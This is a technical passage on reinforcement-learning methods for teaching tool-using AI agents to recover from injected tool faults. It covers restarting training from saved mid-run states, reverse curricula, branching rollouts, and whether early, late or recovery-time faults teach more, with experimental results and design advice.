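Suppose a quarter of runs are impossible and p is 0.2. With w = 1, stopping at the start earns 0.25 on average and continuing earns 0.15, so the agent would learn to give up immediately. With w = 0.5, stopping at the start earns only 0.125, so the agent should continue. If it then finds that retries and substitutes all fail, q might rise to 0.9. Stopping would then earn 0.45 and continuing would earn 0.02.

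An agent can therefore learn both to persist and to stop from a modest reward, especially if the trainer introduces it after the agent has become good at solvable tasks. The trainer can use the injector's records to identify impossible runs and check whether the agent tried the remaining paths. The reward should also depend on what the agent reports. If the receipt is lost and the payment record stays unavailable, the agent should tell the customer that it could not confirm the refund.

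## How can training start in the middle of a run?

Suppose a fault occurs at step 80 of a 100-step task, and a trainer wants eight attempts at the last 20 steps. Running every attempt from the beginning takes 800 steps. If the trainer runs the first 80 steps once, saves the state and restores it for each attempt, the total is 80 + 8 × 20 = 240 steps.

A weak agent benefits even more, because it rarely reaches step 80 with the task intact. If each step has a 2% chance of ruining the task, only 20% of runs get that far. Eight useful attempts from the beginning would take about 40 runs and 3,400 steps. If the trainer saves and reuses one intact prefix, which takes about five runs to get, the total falls to about 560 steps. Using a prefix from a stronger agent or a person would avoid those five runs too.

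A shared prefix also makes group-relative training fairer, because the fault occurs in the same state, with the same number of steps left, in all eight rollouts. The trainer can leave the prefix out of the update so that mishandling the fault doesn't penalize the steps that came before it.

### Working backwards from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on tasks such as sliding a ring onto a peg, where the only reward came from finishing. They began with a single state in which the task was already done, then worked outwards from it:

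1. Put the robot in a state from the current list of starts.
2. Make random movements for 50 time steps to find new states nearby.
3. Train from 200 of the new states and 100 older ones, which keep the robot from forgetting what it has learned.
4. Keep the starts from which the robot succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and search around those next.

When the robot arm trained from random positions instead, it succeeded in about 10% of attempts at the ring task and 2% at turning a key in a lock. It succeeded only when it started with the task almost finished. With the reverse curriculum, it learned to succeed from a wide range of distant positions. It learned more slowly when Florensa and colleagues skipped the selection in step 4.

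The method requires that the trainer can put the agent in any state and knows one finished state. Random actions must also be able to lead from the finished state to the ordinary starting states and back. This last requirement is reasonable for a robot arm but not for the refund agent, because no sequence of random calls can unsend a message to the customer.

A recorded run removes the need for random movements. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent using one recording of an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The agent started near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the recorded score for the remaining part, the researchers moved the start further back, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

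Suppose a task requires N correct actions in a row, with two choices each time and a reward only at the end. Random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward. If training starts near the end and moves the starting point back one action at a time, the agent has one new action to learn at each stage and already knows the rest, so the total is on the order of N² steps. For N = 20, that is about 400 steps instead of about a million.

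The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording and 41,098 for the best earlier method. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen couldn't repeat it to see how much the result varied. They also couldn't find settings that worked throughout two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

Salimans and Chen ran one test that resembles fault injection. When the game repeated the agent's previous action on a random 25% of frames, the average score fell to 10,000. Human players' scores also fall under such disturbances, though by less, according to Salimans and Chen. An agent can evidently learn to finish from every point of one good run and still cope badly when a disturbance makes it deviate from that run. To teach recovery, a trainer has to inject faults after the starting point as well as move the starting point.

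Reverse curricula also shift practice towards the end of the task. If training starts equally often from steps 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 of a 100-step task, the agent practises the last 20 steps five times as often as the first 20. A constant fault rate with a cap puts more faults near the start, so combining the two could spread faults more evenly.

### Reverse curricula for language models

Xi, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to written reasoning in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave a model the opening part of a correct solution and rewarded it for reaching the right answer. There was no environment to restore, so they could move the start just by including more or less of the solution. They chose five or six starting points per solution and compared a schedule that moved from late starts to early ones in stages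 with one, called R3, that mixed all the starts throughout training.

| Training of Llama2-7B | Average score on eight tasks | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct solutions | 60.2 | 41.6 |
| Reinforcement learning from the beginning | 61.5 | 44.7 |
| Reverse curriculum in stages | 62.8 | 47.7 |
| Mixed starts (R3) | 65.6 | 50.5 |

Mixing the starts accounts for more than half of R3's gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. In the staged version, performance dropped sharply when training moved to a new stage, which Xi and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the easy starts. The reinforcement-learning scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best each method reached during training.

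Xi and colleagues also removed one group of starts at a time. Performance fell most without the starts farthest from the answer and hardly changed without the nearest ones. This makes sense because a rollout from a distant start also passes through the later steps. Giving larger rewards for success from harder starts lowered the model's average on three tasks from 63.8 to 60.0 or less.

More recent methods for agents branch from chosen points in a run. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tree-GRPO, in which several rollouts share a prefix and the trainer compares them within and between trees. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) describes PivotRL, which saves computation by running short rollouts from particularly informative states.

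### Mixing ordinary and critical starts

*RICE* is a method for improving an agent whose training has stalled. With probability p, the trainer lets the agent complete a run, uses a mask network to pick the most critical state in it, and starts the next training run from there. Otherwise, the next run starts from the beginning. The agent also gets a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, to encourage exploration. The table shows the rewards on four of the test tasks.

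| Task | Before | More ordinary training | Critical starts only | RICE with randomly chosen states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Hopping robot | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

Training only from critical states left the driving and network-defence agents worse than before. That version also lacked the extra reward for exploring, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. A separate test that varied p measures that effect more directly. Performance was best with p at 0.25 or 0.5, and low when all runs started from the beginning or all started from critical states.

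The choice of state mattered too, since starting from randomly chosen states gave smaller gains and made the network-defence agent worse. But practising from a critical state teaches the agent nothing if it already acts perfectly there. The method also does little for an agent so weak that its own runs never come near the states a good agent would visit.

### Restoring the state of a tool-using agent

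An Atari emulator can save and reload a whole game, but a tool-using agent's state is harder to restore because it is spread over its conversation, the files and databases it works on, and any outside services it has called. Li and colleagues' strict definition of a successful restoration requires any fixed sequence of further actions to have the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. There are three common ways to attempt such a restoration.

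| Method | What the trainer does | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Copies the files, databases and running programs, then loads the copy for each attempt | Changes in outside services, and the real time |
| Replay of actions | Opens a fresh environment and repeats the recorded calls | Random values, new record numbers and web pages that have changed since |
| Edited history | Gives the model a conversation in which the earlier steps have already happened | Everything outside the conversation, unless the trainer changes it to match |

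Restoring a snapshot doesn't reset outside services. If the trainer restores the refund agent's run from step 22, the payment provider still has the refunds from earlier attempts. It could pay the customer again or, if payments carry fixed identifiers, ignore the new refund as a repeat. Including a simulated provider in the snapshot avoids both problems. Time also passes between saving and restoring, so a login can expire or a delivery slot can pass.

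Replay also saves less than the cost example suggests. Each of the eight attempts repeats the 80 recorded calls before the agent takes over, so the total is 880 tool calls, including those in the original run, although the model still chooses only 240 actions. Replay is worthwhile if the model is expensive and the tools are fast, but not if each tool call takes a minute. It is also unsafe with real services, because each attempt would repeat every recorded payment.

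Agents can also have internal state. Salimans and Chen's game-playing agent had a memory of recent frames, so before each start they replayed a short stretch of the recording to rebuild that memory, and they left that stretch out of the training update. A language model can rebuild its internal state from the text of its context, but only if the trainer has all of it. Many models reason at length before each call, and the software around them may hide or delete that reasoning. A prefix with only calls and results then shows the agent what it did but not why. Li and colleagues ran their model with this kind of reasoning switched off, so their results don't show how much losing it matters.

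The researchers ran the reference solution to every task three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and dropped tasks whose results varied. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one source and 9.4% from another. They also froze the versions of all software packages and replayed recorded web responses. But the three runs only show that a correct solution gets a stable result. An agent that takes an unusual path could still meet something that changes between attempts, so a trainer should also compare continuations from the original and restored states.

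For fault training, the trainer has to restore the injector as well. If the original run had used three of its five allowed faults by step 80, an injector that starts counting from zero would allow five more.

### Branching to judge a single decision

Counterfactual Rollout Replay uses restored states to find out whether one action was better than an alternative. Li and colleagues tested it on software repair:

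1. The agent attempts the task eight times.
2. In each run, the trainer picks up to four steps where the agent was uncertain, with a preference for steps that edit files or run commands.
3. At each of these steps, the trainer restores the state, has the agent choose a different action, and lets it finish.
4. The chosen step in the original run gets the advantage

R(original run) − R(alternative run)

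where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every other step gets the run's reward minus the group's average.

Suppose the refund call times out after the refund has gone through. In the original run, the agent retries at once and pays twice, so R is 0. In the branch, it reads the payment record first and completes the task, so R is 1. The retry gets its own advantage of −1, separate from the rest of the run. A single pair of runs is noisy, though. If both actions lead to success half the time, the two results will still differ in half of all comparisons. These errors average out only over many examples.

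With a 14-billion-parameter model, the method solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for ordinary group-relative training on the same number of original runs. The branches made training use 71% more compute. When Li and colleagues ran ordinary training for the same time on the same machine, it completed 37,824 runs instead of 24,000 but still solved only 36.7% of the tasks.

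The advantage depends on keeping the overhead of saving and restoring low. In a smaller experiment with one training run per setting, the method scored 36.2%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. When Li and colleagues doubled the overhead, the score fell to 34.8%, and at four times the overhead it fell to 33.2%, no better than ordinary training.

Li and colleagues also tried using the same branches for training, by training on the alternative run whenever it succeeded and the original failed. With equal computing time and three training runs per method, this scored 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for using the branches to judge actions and 33.3% for ordinary training. Branches after an injected fault may therefore be more useful for judging actions than for supplying extra successful runs to train on, though they did not inject faults.

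### Turning failed calls into starting points

In *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start training from mistakes the agent has just made. The agent first practises as usual. When it makes a wrong tool call, the trainer adds the call and an error message to the conversation, then has the agent try again several times from that point. The trainer treats these new attempts as their own group and computes each one's advantage relative to the others.

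If the call has the wrong format, the error message comes from a fixed template. Otherwise, a second language model compares the call with the correct one and writes a message meant to be realistic without giving away the answer. Two people checked 100 of these messages and judged that 96% revealed nothing they shouldn't.

| Score on BFCL v4, multi-turn tasks | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
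| Ordinary group-relative training | 17.1% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Restarts with one generic error message | 17.8% | 37.3% | 44.0% |
| Restarts with tailored error messages | 20.4% | 40.9% | 46.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the tailored messages. The share of tasks that the largest model completed after an error rose by 5.7 percentage points, while the share it completed without any error rose by 1.75. The method also beat ordinary training by 5 points when both had 432 updates, so the extra training doesn't explain the result.

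The restarts are much simpler than a late fault in a long run. The trainer scores the agent's next call against a known correct call and doesn't let the agent finish the task. Every mistake also produces an error message, even one that a real tool would accept, such as a refund of $48 instead of $84. An agent trained this way learns to respond to faults that an error message reports, but gets no practice at finding unreported ones or undoing a change that has already taken effect.

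### Inserting a mistake into an expert's run

Chen and Yuille work from recorded expert runs and never return to the environment. At each step, they sample four actions from the agent being trained and select the most likely one that differs from the expert's. Training then makes the expert's action more likely and the agent's wrong action less likely.

Some of the training examples also contain an inserted mistake. In one example, the expert looks up a customer and then the customer's order. Chen and Yuille insert a call to the product tool between these two steps, followed by a no-results error. They then add a sentence to the expert's next step to note that the previous call failed, and keep the order lookup as the right action.

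To measure what these recovery contexts contribute, they trained versions without the contexts and tested each version on normal tasks and on tasks with altered wording.

| | Normal tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, full method | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, no inserted mistakes | 89.2% | 78.5% |
| Gemma3-4B, full method | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Gemma3-4B, no inserted mistakes | 76.1% | 65.3% |

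The inserted mistakes clearly helped on the altered tasks, but those tasks change things like tool names, argument order and the length of the prompt. None of the changes makes a tool fail, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents got better at recovering.

The method also limits trainers to inserting mistakes that leave the expert's next action correct, such as a failed lookup that changed nothing. If the inserted mistake were a second refund, the correct next action would be to deal with the overpayment, but the expert's run contains no such action. The agent therefore learns to continue after a harmless error, but not how to repair a harmful one.

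Its main attraction is faster training. On shop tasks from τ-bench, a 9-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 41.4%, similar to the 40.0% from group-relative training with complete rollouts. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as a step of plain imitation, compared with 13.6 times for group-relative training.

### Are these the situations the agent will create?

An expert's prefix may lead to a state that the agent would never reach by itself. Practice there is wasted if the agent's own runs reach step 80 with different files open and a different plan, after several small mistakes. Salimans and Chen saw a mild form of this problem. Their agent could rarely reproduce the exact states in the recording, so it had to learn to handle similar ones.

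The choice of starts can matter in practice because real agents are not optimal, and a borrowed prefix may not cover the important states. In theory, the choice need not matter, because a policy that is optimal for one set of starts is also optimal for another as long as both cover the same states, as Florensa and colleagues point out.

Edited prefixes can also make recovery look easier than it is. Woo and colleagues found that models correct a false claim much more readily when it isn't presented as their own thought. If an inserted mistake doesn't read like something the agent would write, the agent may learn to correct other people's mistakes and still overlook its own.

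The most direct solution is to take prefixes from the agent's own runs, as RICE, Counterfactual Rollout Replay and Fission-GRPO do. This brings back part of the original problem, because a weak agent produces few intact prefixes that reach step 80. A trainer could begin with prefixes from other sources and replace them with the agent's own as it starts to get that far.

Even the agent's own prefixes go out of date as it learns. Zhang and colleagues used the newest mistakes first and found that performance fell when restarts became too infrequent. Chen and Yuille regularly sample new wrong actions from the current agent. Their smallest model benefited from several rounds, while the largest reached its best score after one. But they never update the states, and they acknowledge that their method can't discover situations outside the expert's runs.

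Refreshing the prefixes takes fairly few extra steps. In the 100-step task, using each saved prefix for one group of eight attempts takes an average of 30 steps per attempt. Using it for four groups takes 22.5, so generating a new prefix for every group adds only a third more steps. Starting from the beginning takes 100 steps per attempt.

The results from RICE and R3 also support starting some groups from step 1. If half of the groups start there, the average rises from 240 to 520 steps per group, which is still 35% less than if every group did. These full runs give the agent practice at reaching the late steps and supply new prefixes to save.

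None of these experiments injects a tool fault late in a long run, so the benefit for fault recovery is still an inference. A trainer can check it by testing the agent on complete runs that start at step 1, with the fault injected at step 80. If the agent succeeds more often from the saved starts but not in the complete runs, it has learned to handle the saved situations but not the ones it reaches on its own.

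## Do late, cascading or recovery-time faults teach more than early ones?

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on faults that differ only in the step at which they occur, so the question has no direct answer yet. The available evidence comes from experiments that measured something else or changed several things at once.

One injection schedule teaches more than another if it makes the agent better at handling faults for the same amount of training, without making it worse at ordinary tasks:

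teaching value = (success on unseen faults after training − success on them before) / training compute

The schedule counts as better only if success on tasks without faults does not fall. Unseen faults are ones that were not in training, such as faults in other tools or with other error messages. The test should use the same mix of early, middle and late faults for every schedule, because an agent trained on late faults will probably score best on a test made up mostly of late faults.

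A more damaging fault doesn't necessarily teach an agent more. If a payment tool stops working permanently, every rollout fails and the agent learns nothing. A fault that lowers the success rate from 75% to 50% does less damage, but a group of rollouts will still nearly always include both successes and failures, which the agent can learn from. Most research on the timing of faults measures only the damage.

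### Where errors do the most damage

Studies disagree even about when faults do the most damage. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) divided runs into early, middle and late stages and found that, for most of the models tested, noise in the middle stage did the most harm. It suggests that agents are cautious early on and have few choices left near the end, but in the middle readily accept false information as settled. In the school mathematics problems that Zhang and colleagues corrupted, wrong numbers and wrong operators both did the most damage in the last step, though the paper's appendix shows that position made almost no difference for wrong numbers. Results from phone tasks suggest that faults in the early steps do the most damage.

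Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, recorded agents operating an Android phone and located the first error in each run, at step t. They then restored the phone to one of four checkpoints and let an agent continue:

- t − 1 is the state just before the error.
- t is the state just after it, with the error still in place.
- t + 1⁺ is one step later, after an action copied from an attempt that went on to succeed.
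- t + 1⁻ is also one step later, after an action copied from an attempt that went on to fail.

The agent saw the earlier steps as its own and got no sign that a mistake had occurred. The gain from retrying is the success rate at t − 1 minus the rate at t, which also measures the damage the error did. The gain from a good recovery action is the rate at t + 1⁺ minus the rate at t + 1⁻. The table gives both gains in percentage points, averaged over 18 agents.

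| Step of the first error | Recorded runs | Gain from retrying | Gain from one good recovery action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or earlier | 116 | +8.8 | −1.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.7 | +7.6 |
| 7 or later | 96 | +3.4 | +5.9 |

Early errors did more than twice as much damage as late ones. Returning to the moment before the error helped most when the error was early, while a single good action helped more for late errors. Lim and colleagues suggest that a fresh attempt works well after an early mistake because little history has built up, whereas an agent deep into a task mostly needs the right next move.

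The balance between the two remedies shifted by 12.2 points from the earliest errors to the latest (95% interval 4.1 to 20.8), and it shifted in the same direction for 17 of the 18 agents. But the shift was only 3.3 points (interval −9.9 to 18.0) in recorded runs of 17 steps or more, so the pattern may not hold in long runs. The gain from a recovery action is also based on only 196 of the 312 runs, and it compares a good action with one from a failed attempt rather than with no help.

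The agents made these errors themselves, for example by opening the wrong app, and they did not learn during the test. The results compare two ways of helping an already trained agent recover, so they can't show which errors would be better to train on.

### Early faults and what carries over from them

Early faults have three apparent advantages: they are cheap, they are frequent, and they leave many steps in which to practise recovery.

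Early faults take less compute to train on, mainly because most runs reach an early step intact, whereas a weak agent rarely gets as far as step 80. They don't save compute within a run, because the agent still has to finish the task before it gets a reward. A trainer who can restore saved states needs less compute for late faults, since each attempt covers only the end of the run.

The frequency of early faults depends largely on the injection schedule. A high constant chance per call puts most faults near the start, but a single real outage could happen during any call.

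Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired most errors within a few steps or not at all, so most of the steps after an early fault are ordinary work. Running those steps can still expose a bad repair. For example, an agent that refunds a customer twice at step 23 may discover the mistake when it later reads the records back, and a rollout that stopped at step 25 would miss this.

The best argument for early faults is that what they teach may carry over to later ones. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *AgentRobustBench*. Their test of tool failures always breaks the first call, with a timeout, a server error or one of four other faults. They fixed the position so that timing would not affect comparisons between error types. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples that included misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading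 tool descriptions, but no tool failures.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Success without faults | Success after the first call fails |
|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Half clean, half disturbed examples | 65.8% | 42.6% |
| Disturbed examples only | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Training on disturbed examples made the agent about 9 points better at handling an unseen kind of fault than training on the same amount of clean data, and the agent did no worse on clean tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing 27% of the gap between clean and faulty runs. But about half of the improvement only reversed the effect of clean training, which had made the model worse at handling failed calls than it was before any tool training.

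The agent mostly learned to keep trying. Across 1,194 tests, it gave up without making another call about 240 times, down from 380, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The test gives full credit for calling the right tool again, even when the error was a refused login. If persistence carries over this easily, an agent may not need training on late faults to retry after a late timeout. But these tasks have only a single user turn, so they can't show whether the agent would still persist 80 steps into a run, or whether persistence helps with a fault that a retry won't fix.

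Other tests, including *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* and Kraishan's trials, also concentrate on early calls.

### What late faults could add

People who favour injecting faults late in a run argue that the context is long by then, much work is at stake, and agents rarely encounter such faults by chance.

The effect of a long context is unproven, since no study has tested the same fault at a later step while keeping the evidence against it equally easy to find. Late steps are worth testing because more can be at stake, especially if they include a payment, but it doesn't follow that the agent learns more there. In AndroidFlux, late errors did less damage than early ones.

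Their rarity is a better argument, because a skill the agent never practises may stay weak, and some repairs are only possible late in a task. In the refund run, the agent can't practise correcting a duplicate payment until there has been a payment. The situation matters here, rather than how late it occurs, so a lost receipt at step 3 would teach the same repair if the task began with a payment.

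AndroidFlux adds another possible advantage. If one good action is often enough to recover from a late error, a trainer could restore the state just after the error and have the agent practise only the next action, which would need much less computation than a complete run. But the agent might then learn the right action only in states the trainer has prepared.

### Practice at recovering

The usual argument for injecting faults during recovery is that ordinary runs give agents less practice at recovery than at normal work. Whether agents lack this practice depends on the fault rate. At the 40% rate in BENCH2ROBUST, agents already meet many faults during recovery, mostly near the start of a task. Neither BENCH2ROBUST nor NoisyAgent isolates the effect of recovery-time faults, because both vary the amount and kind of faults but not the timing.

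Lim and colleagues come closer by training an agent on states around first errors. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model 2,400 training examples from different sources. The ordinary examples came from an existing phone-use dataset. A separate reward model scored each action the agent proposed, so the agent didn't have to carry it out.

| Training examples | Success from the start | Success from just after an error |
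|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary only | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| Just after an error only | 18.5% | 30.8% |
| 50% ordinary, 25% just after, 25% just before | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| 40% ordinary, 35% just after, 25% just before | 27.7% | 26.2% |

Training only on states just after an error improved recovery the most, by 9.3 points, but slightly reduced performance on complete tasks. The mixture in the last row improved both, so it is the better choice if clean performance must not fall.

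The evidence is thin, though. The percentages are consistent with 65 test cases, which would make the largest gain six cases. When Lim and colleagues ran one unmodified agent four times on the same 65 cases, it recovered in 14 to 20 of them. They also did not train separate agents on early and late errors, so the gain can't be attributed to timing.

A weak agent can also get no training signal from practising on its own errors. Lim and colleagues used errors from six models, and in the replayed cases that people had checked, the two smallest models recovered from none of their own 19 errors. An agent learns nothing from ordinary group-relative training when every attempt in a group fails. A reward model avoids this problem if its scores are good, but Lim and colleagues found that reward models trained on ordinary phone use ranked recovery actions no better than chance.

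Recovery practice gives an agent extra attempts, so a fair test also has to account for them. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains coding agents on retries after a failed patch and compares them with a control agent that gets the same kind of retries, but whose training prompts omit the failed patch and the checker's feedback. Both agents get that information in the test. This comparison distinguishes the effect of learning from evidence of a failure and the effect of having more attempts. However, each retry starts from a clean reset, so the agent gets no practice at undoing damage.

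There is even less evidence on cascading faults. AndroidFlux covers only first errors and leaves chains of interacting errors to future work. Duan and colleagues studied runs with several errors, but in agents that were not being trained.

### Sparse attacks in games and robots

Older reinforcement-learning research offers some evidence on how often to inject faults. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained agents to play Breakout and Pong until their scores were close to the best they could reach, then continued training while an attacker altered what the agents saw. Scores fell and then recovered when the attacker altered a random 20% or 40% of frames, but had not recovered by the end of the experiment when it altered 80% or 100%. Training under attack also made agents more robust when the attacker later altered every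 frame.

This suggests a limit on the fault rate, which fits NoisyAgent's poor results with noise in every rollout. It is little evidence about timing within a run, because the lower rates gave the agents both longer undisturbed stretches and fewer attacks in total, and every attack came at a random moment. "Late" in this experiment refers to the stage of training, so a late fault can still occur on the first step of a run.

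Takeovers were also equally likely at every step in Tessler and colleagues' robot training. Lin and colleagues chose when to attack, but the agents they attacked had already finished training.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, tested robots against attacks that switched on and off, either regularly or at random. Their method trains a small set of policies and learns during use which one works best. Under these attacks, it earned more reward than earlier methods that prepare a single policy for the worst case. They also tested constant attacks. Under the strongest of these, a simulated walker scored 5,803 with their method and 2,722 with the best earlier one. With no attack, the same two methods scored 6,319 and 4,156. The differences were much smaller for a hopping robot.

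Preparing only for the worst case can evidently reduce ordinary performance. But Liu and colleagues switched the attacks on and off only in the test, so the gain can't be credited to a training schedule. Their training also took about twice as long as the earlier methods, which makes the teaching value per unit of compute less impressive than the scores.

If a schedule always injects the fault at the same step, such as step 80, the agent could also learn to check its work only there. Schott and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an unchanging adversary can similarly overfit to its attacks and stay vulnerable to others.

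### Moving errors within written solutions

The studies that come closest to comparing fault positions in training use written reasoning. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems, and followed each mistake with an admission of it and the correct step. A fifth of the solutions had one to four mistakes, at random positions. More complex ways of choosing the positions did not improve the models' ability to correct errors, though Wu and colleagues give no figures for this.

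The method worked poorly overall, which limits what that result can show about position. One model recognised 94% of inserted Sudoku mistakes but only 8% of mistakes that a model trained on clean solutions had made. For multiplication, the inserted mistakes covered at least 95% of the calculation errors that such models made, so the gap was not due to unrealistic mistakes. Tool faults may transfer better, because they come from outside the agent in real use as well as in training. Still, these results are a reason to test a fault-trained agent on its own mistakes before claiming that it has learned to recover in general.

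In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate mathematics solutions with an error in either the first or the last equation. Errors in the first equation lowered accuracy more. Group-relative reinforcement learning on correct answers then brought the models back to about 60% accuracy. The worst of 360 corrupted versions ended only 1.8 points below a model that had started from correct solutions, so little of the effect of position can have survived.

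In this experiment, the model was supposed to copy the solutions, so the errors were bad examples rather than problems to recover from. An error in the first equation also spread through the rest of the solution, which gave the model more wrong text to learn from. An early tool fault can similarly change everything the agent sees afterwards.

### Why early and late faults are hard to compare

Simply comparing early and late faults is likely to mislead because only fairly good runs reach a late step. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance per step of ending the run, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The agent repairs 70% of faults on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, regardless of the step at which they occur.

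| Step of the fault | Share of surviving runs on easy tasks | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 52% |
| 80 | 96% | 69% |

Survivor bias makes the agent seem much better at repairing late faults, although timing makes no difference to its skill. The bias also affects training, since an agent that meets faults only at step 80 would practise almost entirely on easy tasks. Testers can avoid it by assigning the fault's step at random before each run starts and counting every run, including those that end before the fault. Trainers can restore early and late states from the same tasks.

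The compute needed and the difficulty also change with the step at which the fault is injected. The next table uses the earlier three-state model with no permanent errors, an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.1. The task has 100 steps, and each group has eight rollouts. A group is useful if it contains both successes and failures.

| Step of the fault | Success after the fault | Useful groups per 10,000 steps, starting from step 1 | Useful groups per 10,000 steps, starting from a saved state |
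|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 7 | 7 |
| 50 | 91% | 7 | 12 |
| 80 | 82% | 10 | 33 |
| 95 | 40% | 12 | 73 |
| 99 | 10% | 7 | 53 |

With saved states, faults at step 95 produce about ten times as many useful groups as faults at step 10, partly because the rollouts are shorter and partly because the success rate is closer to 50%. Neither reason means that the agent learns more from a late group. If some errors become permanent, the success rates change, and the best step for training may be different.

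To isolate the effect of timing, a trainer should therefore match the success rates, for example by making the early fault last two calls and the late fault only one. The trainer should then give each schedule the same number of useful groups and report the compute separately. Otherwise, one schedule could do better because its difficulty is better calibrated, regardless of when its faults occur.

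*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) injects helpful information instead of faults, but its method could also be used to time faults. It removes part of an agent's instructions and supplies it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected run. The expected length comes from the same model's runs with full instructions, so 50% means about half of that model's usual work on the task. When the missing part was the goal, agents scored 0.78 if they received it at the 10% point and 0.40 if they never did. Some tasks were so short that all five points fell on the first action, and a fault experiment should leave such tasks out.

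The experiment would have to be fairly large. Detecting a 5-point difference in success rate between two agents that succeed about half the time takes roughly 1,570 test runs per agent at the usual 80% power. Each schedule also needs several training runs, because two agents trained on the same schedule can differ by that much by chance.

A smaller first attempt could use the 2,080 states in Lim and colleagues' data that were recorded just after a first error. A trainer could give one agent states where that error came in the first three steps and another agent an equal number where it came at step 7 or later, using only tasks that have both early and late errors.
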